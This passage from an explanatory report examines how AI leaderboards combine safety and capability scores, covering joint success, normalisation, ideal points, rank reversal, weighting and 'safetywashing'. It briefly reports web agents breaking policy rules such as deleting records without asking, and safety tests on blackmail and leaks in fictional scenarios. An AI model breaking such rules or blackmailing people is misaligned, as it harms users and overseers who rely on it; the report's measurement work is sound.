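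Two overall scores only set limits on joint success, which can't exceed the lower score or fall below s + c − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). If P's and Q's scores came from such tasks, P's joint success would lie between 0.60 and 0.65 and Q's between 0.54 and 0.77, so either could be ahead. The product gives the exact figure only when completing a task and following the rules are statistically independent. Jindal and colleagues interpret their product as meaning that the model neither refused nor gave a harmful response, which requires independence. The error is small in their case. GPT-4o avoided harm in about 94% of conversations and engaged in about 83%, so the share in which it did both lies between 77% and 83%, compared with a product of 78%.

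In practice, the overlap between completing tasks and following rules varies a great deal. Levy and colleagues gave three web agents 375 tasks with 3,057 policy rules, such as asking the user before deleting a record. The agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without a violation (joint success), so they broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed. Joint success fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while completion hardly changed. Joint success on a benchmark therefore depends partly on how many rules its designers attach to each task.

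Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite overlap in *AeroCopilotBench*, which tests models in a simulated cockpit. Twelve models acted as the monitoring pilot in 73 emergencies, three times each. A run counted as a success only if the model reached every goal and never broke a safety rule from the aircraft's handbook. Of 2,628 runs, 296 broke a rule, but 276 of those had also failed to complete the task. The safety requirement changed the result of only 20 runs, so the main metric is nearly the same as the completion rate.

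One weakness of joint success is that it gives a safe failure and a dangerous failure the same zero. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 130 of its 219 runs and Qwen3.7-max in 129, but Gemini broke a safety rule in one run and Qwen in 21. Yuan and colleagues therefore report safety compliance separately. A distance score based on completion and compliance would reflect some of that difference.

*Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) uses a graded version that treats harmful help as worse than no help. It rates the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 1, makes the rating negative if the response is unsafe, and averages the results. A model that was always fully helpful but unsafe half the time would therefore score 0, the same as a model that gave only useless replies.

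Joint success and its graded version can be calculated only when each task is scored for both safety and usefulness. A leaderboard that measures safety on one set of questions and capability on another, such as mathematics problems, cannot show whether an agent is safe and useful on the same task. It can only combine overall scores, and any formula for doing so will rank agents X and Y equally.

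## How do normalisation and the choice of ideal point change the result?

The comparisons so far have used scores between 0 and 1, with 1 as a perfect result on both metrics. Raw results such as chess-style ratings and attack costs aren't on that scale, so a publisher has to convert them before combining them. A publisher who uses the distance score also has to decide which value counts as ideal. Either decision can change which model comes first.

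### Four ways to convert a score

| Method | Converted value of a raw score x | What the top of the scale means |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounds | (x − L) / (H − L), where the publisher sets the limits L and H in advance | The upper limit, for example every answer correct |
| Min–max | The same formula, but L and H are the lowest and highest scores among the models present | The best model in the group |
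| z-score | (x − mean) / SD, using the group's mean and standard deviation (SD) | There is no top |
| Rank | Rivals beaten / number of rivals | Beating every rival |

Epoch AI uses fixed bounds for the benchmarks behind its capability index. If a model could score above zero by guessing, Epoch rescales the results so that guessing scores 0. With four answer choices per question, guessing scores about 0.25, so a raw score of 0.70 becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. Fixed bounds can also come from other models. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 0 is the score of a model the developers want to match or exceed, and 1 is the score of a stronger model they are currently targeting.

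*TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data science, uses min–max scaling because its tasks have different metrics, some of which measure error. It first flips the sign of the error metrics so that higher is always better.

Normalisation affects an average and a distance differently. Subtracting the same L from every model's score lowers every average by the same amount, so only the division can change the order. If safety scores span 0.10, min–max scaling multiplies every safety gap by ten, which gives safety more influence on the average. The distance score also depends on the division, and on where the top of the scale lies, because it measures shortfalls from there.

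Ranking discards the size of every gap, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.30. The OECD handbook calls ranking the simplest normalisation method and notes that it is unaffected by outliers but loses all information about absolute levels.

### Why z-scores have no natural ideal

A z-score measures how many standard deviations a model is above or below the group's average. The average model gets 0, but no fixed z-score represents a perfect result. Even the highest possible z-score depends on the number of models. In a group of n models it is √(n − 1), which is 3 for ten models and 5 for 26.

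A publisher who wants to combine z-scores with the distance formula has to choose an ideal point, because z-scores have no maximum. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) uses a conversion that could supply one. It limits z-scores to the range −c to c, then adds c and divides by 2c. With c = 2, the average becomes 0.5, and z-scores of 2 and 3.5 both become 1. Choosing c therefore sets the ideal point at a z-score of c.

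An average of z-scores needs no ideal point, but one extreme value can distort it. *Dynaboard* (2021) describes a platform that scored language models on performance and on other metrics such as memory use. With this average, T5 often ranked below a baseline that always gives the most common answer, because T5's memory use was so far from the other models'. *Dynaboard* instead estimated how much of each metric users would give up for one more point of performance, and used that rate to convert each metric into points of performance.

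### Moving the ideal point

Suppose one model scores 0.90 on safety and 0.50 on capability, and another scores 0.70 and 0.62. Their averages are 0.70 and 0.66. Ranking them by average shortfall from the ideal point gives the same order wherever that point is, because moving it changes both models' average shortfalls by the same amount.

The straight-line distance does depend on it. The table keeps the safety ideal at 1 and moves only the capability ideal.

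| Capability ideal | Distance of (0.90, 0.50) | Distance of (0.70, 0.62) | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.48 | The more capable one |
| 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Tie |
| 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.30 | The safer one |

A publisher might choose an ideal score of 1.00 because it means every answer is correct, or 0.65 because no model has scored higher. Both choices are defensible, but they give opposite rankings.

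Han and colleagues proved a lemma in 2023 that explains the direction of the change. Take two models that are equally far from the ideal point, and move the ideal outward on one metric, accuracy in their case. The less accurate model is then further away than the more accurate one. If a is a model's accuracy shortfall, f its fairness shortfall and b the distance the ideal moves, the squared distance changes from a² + f² to:

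(a + b)² + f² = a² + f² + 2ab + b²

Raising the ideal value for accuracy increases the squared distance more for the model with the larger accuracy shortfall. If a model's shortfall is a and the ideal rises by b, its squared distance grows by 2ab + b², and only 2ab differs between models. For example, suppose the ideal is 0.82 for accuracy and 1 for fairness. A model with accuracy 0.62 and fairness 0.85 and another with accuracy 0.75 and fairness 0.76 are both 0.25 away. If the accuracy ideal rises to 1, their distances become 0.41 and 0.35, so the second model ranks higher.

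The same algebra applies when the models don't start tied. Each move of the ideal point outward on capability favours the more capable model further, until it overtakes the other model or, if it was already ahead, extends its lead. The value 0.82 is the accuracy of an ordinary classifier, which Han and colleagues considered a sensible limit for debiasing methods because these usually reduce accuracy. They still used (1, 1) in their results table for consistency. Moving the ideal point doesn't change how methods compare on their area under the curve, because it adds the same region for every method.

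### An ideal that moves with the competition

Some researchers take the ideal point from the models they are comparing. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2024), in *Balancing the Scales*, trained classifiers to predict people's professions from biographies while keeping the gap in recognition rates between men and women small. Their ideal point combines the best accuracy and the smallest gap among all the models they evaluated.

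Applying this rule to four versions of one of their classifiers shows how fragile it can be. The versions differ in how much weight each training example gets. The table compares three ideal points, with the shortest distance in each column in bold.

| Training examples | Accuracy (%) | Gender gap | Distance from the best of all four | Distance from the best of the first three | Distance from 100% accuracy and no gap |
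|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority gender in each profession weighted up | 79.8 | 6.9 | **0.85** | 0.30 | 21.3 |
| Genders weighted equally within each profession | 80.1 | 7.1 | 1.00 | **0.20** | **21.1** |
| Majority gender in each profession weighted down | 79.3 | 7.9 | 1.97 | 1.28 | 22.2 |
| Rare combinations of profession and gender weighted up | 72.1 | 6.1 | 8.00 | – | 28.6 |

The fourth version ranks last by a wide margin, but including it changes which of the others ranks first. It has the smallest gender gap, so including it lowers the ideal gap from 6.9 to 6.1, which favours the version with a gap of 6.9. Gaps and accuracies varied by a few tenths of a point between training runs, so the top two versions are practically tied, but the same mechanism would apply to larger differences.

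Setting the ideal below the true maximum also penalises models that exceed it, because squaring the difference treats a surplus like a shortfall. With the capability ideal at 0.65, a model at (0.70, 0.80) is 0.34 away, further than the model at (0.70, 0.62), although it is just as safe and more capable. *Beam Model Technical Report* keeps values above 1 instead of cutting them off, which suits an average but would have this effect under the distance score.

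Setting the ideal point at human performance has the same flaw. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) sets human performance at 1000 on its GDPval-AA rating, where Claude Fable 5 scores 1818 and GPT-5.5 scores 1531. With 1000 as the ideal, the distance formula would put Claude Fable 5 further from it than GPT-5.5, even though Claude Fable 5 scores higher. Capping scores at the ideal removes this penalty but also ignores any gains above it.

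### How a weak newcomer changes the winner

Min–max scaling can reorder two models when a third is added. Suppose three models have (safety, capability) scores of (0.90, 0.50), (0.80, 0.70) and (0.72, 0.30). Safety runs from 0.72 to 0.90 and capability from 0.30 to 0.70, so scaling puts the first model at (1.00, 0.50) and the second at (0.44, 1.00). The first then ranks above the second on both the average (0.75 to 0.72) and the distance score (0.65 to 0.61).

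Now a fourth model joins the ranking, at (0.20, 0.40). It is worse than both leaders on both metrics, so it cannot win. But it widens the range of safety scores to 0.20–0.90, which raises the second model's scaled safety score from 0.44 to 0.86. The second model now wins under both rules, although neither leader's raw scores changed.

| Method | First model, before | Second model, before | First model, after | Second model, after |
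|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounds of 0 and 1, average | 0.70 | **0.75** | 0.70 | **0.75** |
| Fixed bounds of 0 and 1, distance score | 0.64 | **0.75** | 0.64 | **0.75** |
| Min–max, average | **0.75** | 0.72 | 0.75 | **0.93** |
| Min–max, distance score | **0.65** | 0.61 | 0.65 | **0.90** |
| z-scores, average | **0.63** | 0.57 | 0.54 | **1.03** |
| Ranks, average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

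The second model trails by 0.10 on safety, which is 56% of the safety range among the first three models and 14% of the range among all four. Adding the fourth model does not change the capability range, so it reduces the importance of safety relative to capability. Removing an obviously unsafe model from the list would have the opposite effect.

Using ranks leaves the two leaders tied here, but ranks can also cause reversals. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) gives an example with two models that score 10, 10, 10 and 12, 12, 8 on three tests. The second wins two tests out of three. Adding a model that scores 9, 9, 9 gives both a mean win rate of two thirds, because the new model beats the second on the last test and never beats the first. Each further copy of the new model puts the first further ahead. So on a leaderboard that ranks by win rate, a company that submits several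 similar versions of a mediocre model can change the order of its rivals. Gordienko and colleagues note that ranking each pair of models by which one wins on more datasets avoids this, because no other model enters the comparison. But the results can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

### What decision analysts learned from TOPSIS

Decision analysts call these changes rank reversals and have argued about them for decades. In a classic case from the analytic hierarchy process, a method that derives scores from pairwise comparisons, adding a clearly inferior option changes the order of the others. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) gives an example in which two options score 0.60 and 0.40, then 0.45 and 0.50 after a third is added with a score of 0.05. *How to support the application of multiple criteria decision analysis?*, a review of decision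 analysis methods, lists weighted sums, which include averages, among the methods that can reverse rankings when their normalisation depends on the options being compared.

In *On rank reversal and TOPSIS method*, García-Cascales and Lamata (2012) changed the TOPSIS algorithm to prevent rank reversal. Costa, Lima and colleagues (2026) review this and other attempts in *TOPSIS-RAD*. They attribute rank reversal to the reference points and the normalisation, because TOPSIS calculates both from the options present.

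Preventing rank reversal requires fixing both the normalisation and the reference points. García-Cascales and Lamata replaced the original normalisation with division by the highest value, which helps only partly, so they also added imaginary best and worst options to keep the reference points fixed. De Farias Aires and Ferreira later proposed setting a range for each metric in advance, such as 0 to 10, and using it for both the normalisation and the reference points. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, also traces rank reversal in a supplier-selection example to normalisation, although its scoring formula is quite different from that of TOPSIS.

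Decision theorists José Figueira and Bernard Roy have argued that a method needn't avoid reversals if it doesn't assume that preferences are transitive (that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). That defence is weaker for a leaderboard, because readers take each model's score as a fact about that model.

### When a test becomes too easy or too hard

Fixed bounds stop other models from affecting a score, but the tests can change. A test is saturated when most models score close to the maximum, as they do on about a third of Libra-Leaderboard's safety datasets.

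When the safety test is nearly saturated, the distance score produces something close to a capability ranking. Suppose one model scores 0.99 on safety and 0.70 on capability, and a second scores 0.93 and 0.72. The average ranks the first model ahead, by 0.845 to 0.825, while the distance score ranks the second ahead, by 0.796 to 0.788. The second model fails seven times as many safety tests, but its safety shortfall of 0.07 is small next to the capability shortfalls of 0.30 and 0.28, and squaring makes it relatively smaller still.

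If safety scores run from 0.95 to 0.99, min–max scaling stretches them over the whole range from 0 to 1. On a test with 100 prompts, a difference of four replies would then separate a score of 0 from a score of 1. The OECD handbook and *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* both warn that the method can exaggerate small differences.

When systems tie on one metric, the other metric alone decides their order. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a 2025 competition for AI agents that handle industrial equipment, in which four teams shared the top public planning score of 72.73. Ties were likely because the test had only 11 scenarios, each worth about 9 points. The four teams' order in the final ranking depended entirely on their execution scores.

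Publishers usually respond to saturation with harder tests, which cause the opposite problem. If a new capability test halves every model's capability score, model P goes from (0.65, 0.95) to (0.65, 0.475), and model Q from (0.77, 0.77) to (0.77, 0.385).

| | P, old test | Q, old test | P, harder test | Q, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | **0.80** | 0.77 | 0.56 | **0.58** |
| Distance score | 0.75 | **0.77** | **0.55** | 0.54 |

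Halving the capability scores reverses both rankings. P's capability lead shrinks from 0.18 to 0.09, so the average now favours the safer model. The distance score now favours P, because both models fall further short of perfect capability than of perfect safety, which gives P's remaining lead more weight than before. Min–max scaling and z-scores would give the same results for both tests, because halving every score also halves the range and the standard deviation.

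Capability tests change quickly. Version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, from June 2026, included Humanity's Last Exam, SciCode and GPQA. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* for version 5.0.1 lists HLE-Diamond and a hard subset of the CritPt test, and no longer includes SciCode or GPQA. Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 on version 5.0, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. If a leaderboard divided that score by 100 and combined it with a safety score of 0.80, capability would account for 93% of the model's squared shortfall.

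### Safety scores with no maximum

An open-ended metric, such as the attack cost on FAR.AI's security leaderboard, has no perfect value. The same can be true of capability indexes. Epoch AI states that its index has no maximum and that its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

When scores are divided by the leader's score, the result depends on where the scale starts. Claude Opus 4.1's 144.34 is 92% of GPT-5.4's 156.22. If Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, which would change nothing about the models, the figure would be 79%. The OECD handbook gives a similar example, dividing two countries' temperatures by the higher one and averaging the result with humidity. One country's composite rises slightly from one year to the next in Celsius but falls in Fahrenheit. Min–max scaling avoids this problem because subtracting the minimum removes any arbitrary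 starting point.

Attack costs also vary by orders of magnitude. If three models cost $100, $10,000 and $1 million to break, min–max scaling on dollars gives them 0, 0.01 and 1, so the first two score almost the same. The handbook's remedy for skewed data is to take logarithms first, which gives 0, 0.5 and 1. Each tenfold increase then counts the same, so the same number of extra dollars raises a weakly protected model's score more than a strongly protected one's.

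The publisher still has to choose a ceiling for the safety scale. Suppose a leaderboard scores safety by the logarithm of the cost of breaking a model, with $100 scored as 0. One model costs $10,000 to break and has a capability score of 0.90. Another costs $1 million to break and has a capability score of 0.45.

| Attack cost that counts as perfect | Average, $10,000 model | Average, $1 million model | Distance score, $10,000 model | Distance score, $1 million model |
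|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.70 | **0.73** | **0.64** | 0.61 |
| $100 million | **0.62** | 0.56 | 0.52 | **0.55** |

The average changes as well, because a higher ceiling stretches the scale and shrinks the safety gap between the models from 0.50 to 0.33. Moving the ideal point by itself would not change the average's ranking. The smaller gap also affects the distance score, but the more secure model no longer has a perfect safety score and the less secure one is further from the ideal, which matters more once the shortfalls are squared.

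Technical considerations don't determine which ceiling is right. A publisher could justify one by estimating the most an attacker could plausibly spend, since raising the cost of an attack beyond that adds little safety. Costa and colleagues recommend a similar approach for TOPSIS, capping every score at the user's desired level so that an extreme result on one metric can't stretch the scale. Their method also removes options below a minimum acceptable level before normalising, which would have kept the model at (0.20, 0.40) from changing the winner in the earlier example.

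### Keeping a ranking stable

The effect of these choices depends on the data. *Entropy and Normalization in MCDA* (2026) ran TOPSIS with seven normalisations on the same data with equal weights and got noticeably different rankings, but two options that were strong and well balanced across the metrics always took the top two places. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a benchmark of how far prompts change a language model's register, replacing a ceiling at the 95th percentile with the highest score in the group did not change the ranking. A ranking that changes under such a check partly reflects the formula, so one that stays the same is more credible.

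The OECD handbook advises publishers to choose a normalisation that suits the data and the purpose, document it, and test how much it affects the result. It suggests dealing with outliers before normalising. The Environmental Sustainability Index, for instance, moves values below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th to those limits. On a leaderboard with 26 models, 2.5% is less than one model, so the same adjustment would do little.

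For multi-year rankings, the handbook describes fixing the mean and standard deviation, or the minimum and maximum, at their values in a reference year. Later scores can then exceed 1, which is harmless in an average but requires a cap under the distance score. Taking the minimum and maximum over all years keeps every score between 0 and 1, but the publisher must recalculate old scores whenever a new extreme appears.

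| Choice | Can a new model change the order of two others? |
|---|---|
| Fixed bounds and a fixed ideal point | No |
| Bounds, or mean and standard deviation, frozen at a reference date | No, until the publisher updates them |
| Fixed bounds, with the best scores present as the ideal | Not under the average, but yes under the distance score |
| Min–max scaling or z-scores over the models present | Yes |
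| Average ranks or win rates | Yes |

Artificial Analysis's Briefcase test produces a chess-style rating that can keep changing after publication. Raschka explains that the official total uses a frozen copy of that rating. As a result, the published parts may no longer add up exactly to the total.

Fixed bounds also go out of date. Costa and colleagues note that when a metric's limits are unknown, a new option can fall outside the range. The publisher must then exclude it or change the range, which makes rank reversals possible again. A range can also be too wide. If every result on a scale from 0 to 100 lies between 15 and 40, and 35 is already very good, distance from 100 is a poor measure of quality. *Beam Model Technical Report* addresses this by replacing the upper reference with a stronger model as development progresses, and notes that totals are directly comparable only if they use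 the same references. A public leaderboard could do the same by numbering its versions and recalculating every model's score for each one.

Changes to Libra-Leaderboard's tests could shift its scores even though its ideal point is fixed. Li and colleagues planned quarterly test samples, and safety scores would fall if one sample were harder than the last. Libra-Leaderboard doesn't explain how it normalises capability scores, so these might also depend on which models are in the table.

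## What do the weights in a combined score mean?

In a weighted average, the weights set an exchange rate between metrics. If safety has weight w and capability has weight 1 − w, one point of safety makes up for w / (1 − w) points of capability, so weights of 50% each trade the two one for one. Publishers usually present weights as a statement of importance, but a metric's influence on the ranking also depends on how much the models differ on it and how it correlates with the other metrics.

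### Half the weight and almost none of the influence

Suppose four models have similar safety scores and very different capability scores, and a publisher averages the two with equal weights.

| Model | Safety | Capability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.790 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.635 |

The averages rank the models in order of capability. Raising the weight on safety does not change this order until the weight passes 88%, because no model is more than 0.02 safer than the one ranked just above it, while each is 0.15 less capable. Safety has half the weight but accounts for only 0.4% of the variance in the averages.

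Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure a metric's influence by how much the variance of the composite would shrink, on average, if that metric were the same for everyone. When the relationship is a straight line, this equals the squared correlation between the metric and the composite. They give the example of a university dean who averages scores for publications, teaching and administration with equal weights. If the three are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of the others, publications account for 7/9 of the variance of the average, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for those two, but its own formula gives 1/9.)

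Rescaling all three metrics to the same variance doesn't fully solve the dean's problem. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, each has a squared correlation of 0.66 with the average, compared with 0.23 for publications. A lecturer could fairly complain that research counts for too little, even though the formula gives all three metrics equal weight.

The same mismatch appears in published rankings. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 1/9 and life expectancy 1/3, but holding either one fixed would have cut the variance of the index by about 80%. The four indicators correlated so strongly that Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". A 2008 university ranking gave the teacher-student ratio and citations a weight of 20% each, but holding the ratio fixed would have cut the variance of the score by 21%, and holding citations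 fixed would have cut it by 38%.

The largest mismatch was in the Sustainable Society Index, which gave two of its five parts equal weights of 2/7 (about 29%). Holding the first constant would have removed about two thirds of the variance in the index, and holding the second constant less than a tenth, because some of the parts were negatively correlated. To match the declared importance, the first would have needed a weight of 16% and the second 41%. For four other indices, no set of positive weights could have produced the declared importance.

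With only two metrics, equal influence is always achievable. An older measure, the effective weight, divides the covariance between a weighted metric and the composite by the variance of the composite. Two metrics have equal effective weights when

w × SD of safety = (1 − w) × SD of capability

whatever their correlation. For the four models above, this requires a weight of 94% on safety. But then one point of safety would offset 15 points of capability, which few people would defend. A single weight can't set both the influence and the exchange rate. Dividing each score by its standard deviation first, as z-scores do, hides the same exchange rate inside the scaling.

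An effective weight can also be negative. If the four safety scores ran from 0.80 for the most capable model to 0.83 for the least capable, safety's effective weight would be −7%, and the least safe model would rank first. Paruolo and colleagues prefer their own measure partly because it can't be negative. In this case, though, safety's influence by that measure would be 100%, because squaring a correlation removes its sign. Publishers should therefore report the correlation's sign as well.

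The spread of scores depends on the test. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark, scores run from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If these were combined with capability scores that vary by only 0.06, as those in *EvalSafetyGap* do, safety would separate the models more with a 10% weight than capability would with 90%.

### Weights inside the distance score

The distance score can also take a weight:

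D = 1 − √(w(1 − s)² + (1 − w)(1 − c)²)

Setting w to 1/2 gives LibrAI's formula. One point of safety is then worth this many points of capability:

w(1 − s) / ((1 − w)(1 − c))

The weight multiplies the ratio of the shortfalls, so the exchange rate between safety and capability still varies from model to model. At (0.90, 0.40), equal weights make a point of safety worth only a sixth of a point of capability. To make them worth the same there, w / (1 − w) has to be 6, which puts a weight of 6/7, or about 86%, on safety. With that weight, a point of safety for model P, at (0.65, 0.95), would be worth 42 points of capability.

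The next table compares P, the balanced model Q at (0.77, 0.77) and the model at (0.90, 0.40). It shows which weights on safety rank each one first.

| First place | Weighted average | Weighted distance score |
|---|---|---|
| P (0.65, 0.95) | Below 60% | Below 42% |
| Q (0.77, 0.77) | 60% to 74% | 42% to 88% |
| (0.90, 0.40) | Above 74% | Above 88% |

The distance score ranks the balanced model first over a much wider range of weights than the average does. The very safe model also needs a higher safety weight to rank first under the distance score, because its large capability shortfall still counts heavily after squaring.

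The effect of a weight also depends on where it appears in the formula. TOPSIS multiplies each column by its weight before squaring, so a weight twice as large counts four times as much. If LibrAI's formula used weights this way, a 71% weight on safety would be enough to make a point of safety and a point of capability worth the same at (0.90, 0.40). A reader told only that "safety counts for 70%" couldn't work out how much capability a point of safety is worth.

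### Weights that nobody chose

The number of tests in each group acts as a weight. If Libra-Leaderboard's safety score is an average over datasets, and the total is a simple average of safety and capability, its two over-sensitivity datasets have about 1.8% of the total weight. Adding ten datasets of disguised attacks would raise the share of attacks in the safety score from 32% to 42%, even if nobody had decided that attacks matter more.

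A scoring rule can also contain weights. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main metric, F1, is the harmonic mean of the proportion of "unsafe" labels that are right and the proportion of unsafe records that the model catches, so correctly labelling a record as safe earns no direct credit.

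Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although they could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records and scored only 0.702. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the program that always answers "unsafe" a score of 0.5. A composite that included F1 would therefore give false alarms too little weight, whatever weight the publisher put on the benchmark.

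### Counting the same thing twice

Suppose a safety score averages two nearly identical jailbreak tests and one test of whether a model answers harmless questions. One model scores 0.90, 0.90 and 0.50, and another scores 0.70, 0.70 and 0.80. The first averages 0.77 and the second 0.73. Counting only one of the jailbreak tests reverses the order, with averages of 0.70 and 0.75.

The composite score in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (November 2026) gives attack success about half the weight instead of a quarter, because two of its four sub-scores measure nearly the same thing. One is the success rate of disguised requests, and the other is the increase in success that disguise brings over plain requests. Plain requests rarely succeeded, so the two sub-scores correlate at 0.996.

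The duplicate seems to have little effect on the results. Recalculating the composite from the study's figures without it moves Phi-3.5-mini from about 78 to 79 and Llama-3.1-70B from about 84 to 83. The study scales every sub-score relative to the models included and warns against using the composite "as a calibrated metric".

A simple remedy is to merge tests that measure nearly the same thing. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) averages three jailbreak tests into a single score. These three correlate clearly with one another, while many of the other safety tests hardly correlate. The averaging is meant to simplify the evaluation, but it also prevents jailbreaks from counting three times.

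### Safety tests that measure capability

A combined score can also count capability twice if its safety tests partly measure capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked a range of safety benchmarks for this in *Safetywashing*. They combined a dozen capability benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Then they calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

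About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.79 for MT-Bench, which scores the quality of conversations. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Jailbreak and bias tests had low or negative correlations with capability. Scores for sycophancy, a model's tendency to repeat the user's opinion, got worse as capability rose.

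These correlations determine what a composite measures. If a publisher averages each model's safety and capability ranks, and the two ranks correlate at ρ, the average correlates with capability at √((1 + ρ) / 2). The table applies this formula to five of the benchmarks.

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation of the equal-weight average with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 | 0.95 |
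| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 | 0.59 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 | 0.41 |
| Knowledge useful for biological weapons (less is better) | −0.88 | 0.25 |

A ranking that gives safety 50% of the weight would be close to a plain capability ranking if its safety score came from TruthfulQA, but would hardly reflect capability if that score came from the weapons test.

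The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of property to measure. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways on the same questions. The Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, because it includes a term that shrinks as accuracy rises, while the calibration error correlated with accuracy at 0.20.

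A safety test can be sound even if its scores correlate with capability. Someone choosing a model may not care whether it avoids falsehoods because of special training or because it knows more. But the correlation is a problem for a leaderboard that aims to encourage safety work, since a developer could raise both halves of the composite just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when capability gains pass as safety progress.

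Later studies don't show a stable relationship between safety and capability scores. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' tendency towards unsafe behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety scores and their LMArena ratings.

Wang and colleagues used newer models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with the knowledge tests MMLU and GPQA. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was 0.08 for 21 models and 0.34 for 41. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 for 21 models and −0.16 for 40. Both differences could be due to chance, but they show that a correlation from about 20 models is weak evidence. This matters for Libra-Leaderboard, whose first release covers 26 models.

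They also ran three safety benchmarks for AI agents on the same 18 models and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4% of the safe records, the lowest share of any model. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score better because it is less capable. A publisher that replaced one of these benchmarks with another could change the order of its table without changing any weights.

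### Who should set the weights?

Equal weights are easy to explain and check, and a publisher can't adjust them to favour a particular model. But they treat a point of safety as worth a point of capability, which is a judgement about what matters, even if nobody made it deliberately.

Experts can supply judgements that the data don't contain, for example that help with a biological weapon is worse than a rude reply. In a method called budget allocation, each expert distributes 100 tokens among the metrics. Paruolo and colleagues point out that experts use the tokens to express importance, but in the formula they act as exchange rates. Asking how many points of capability an expert would give up for one point of safety would avoid the confusion, though the answers would still depend on who was on the panel.

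Deriving weights from the data removes the panel. Principal component analysis can do this, but the results are hard to interpret, and an index of product market regulation switched from it to a simpler method. Another method, CRITIC, scales each metric from 0 to 1 by min–max scaling and then calculates:

weight of a metric ∝ its SD × the sum of (1 − its correlation with each other metric)

CRITIC handles the double-counting example well. If the three tests have equal standard deviations, the two jailbreak tests correlate perfectly, and neither correlates with the third, each jailbreak test gets 25% of the weight and the third test gets 50%. However, CRITIC also gives more weight to noise. If two sound tests correlate at 0.7 and a third gives random results with the same standard deviation, the random test gets the largest share of the weight, 43%.

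When safety and capability are the only metrics, CRITIC's correlation term is the same for both and cancels out. The weights then depend only on standard deviation, which doesn't measure how much safety matters. Where correlations affect the weights, the correlations may be unstable. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two of their safety scores across seven models and 0.02 across 18.

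In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rated 158 benchmarks on how well each separates models, how much room for improvement it leaves and how widely developers of capable models report it. CRITIC gave these qualities nearly equal weights of 32.6%, 35.7% and 31.6%. When the smallest score gap that counts as a real difference between two models was raised from 1.5% to 5% of the range, the weight on separating models rose from 32% to 39%. A technical setting can therefore shift weights that are meant to be objective.

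Zhu and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that CRITIC gives consistently steadier rankings than equal weights. When they added the largest amount of random noise to the scores, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.858 under CRITIC and 0.843 under equal weights. When they removed 60% of the models, the correlation was slightly higher under equal weights (0.930) than under CRITIC (0.926).

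Letting readers choose the weights makes sense when they disagree about values, since a bank and a children's charity have good reasons to differ. But developers can then advertise whichever weights put their model first. They also have less reason to improve safety without a common ranking, and LibrAI published an overall score to encourage such improvement. Someone who raised the safety weight from 50% to 80% for the four models in the first table would see no change in the order and might wrongly conclude that the models are equally safe.

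Publishers could show the range of weights over which each model comes first, as in the table for P and Q. Paruolo and colleagues recommend reporting each metric's actual influence and not combining dimensions that trade off strongly against each other. The second recommendation could apply to safety and capability. On *ELBench*, where safer models tended to do worse on basic education, it would favour publishing separate scores.

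## How much do rankings change when the combining rule changes?

P and Q swap places when the distance score replaces the average, but they are invented models whose scores make the difference easy to see. Li and colleagues compare the formulas on a chart of contour lines but don't show how their 26 models would rank under an average. Other benchmarks publish both safety and capability scores for the same models, so anyone can rank those models under several rules and count the changes.

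### When two models swap places

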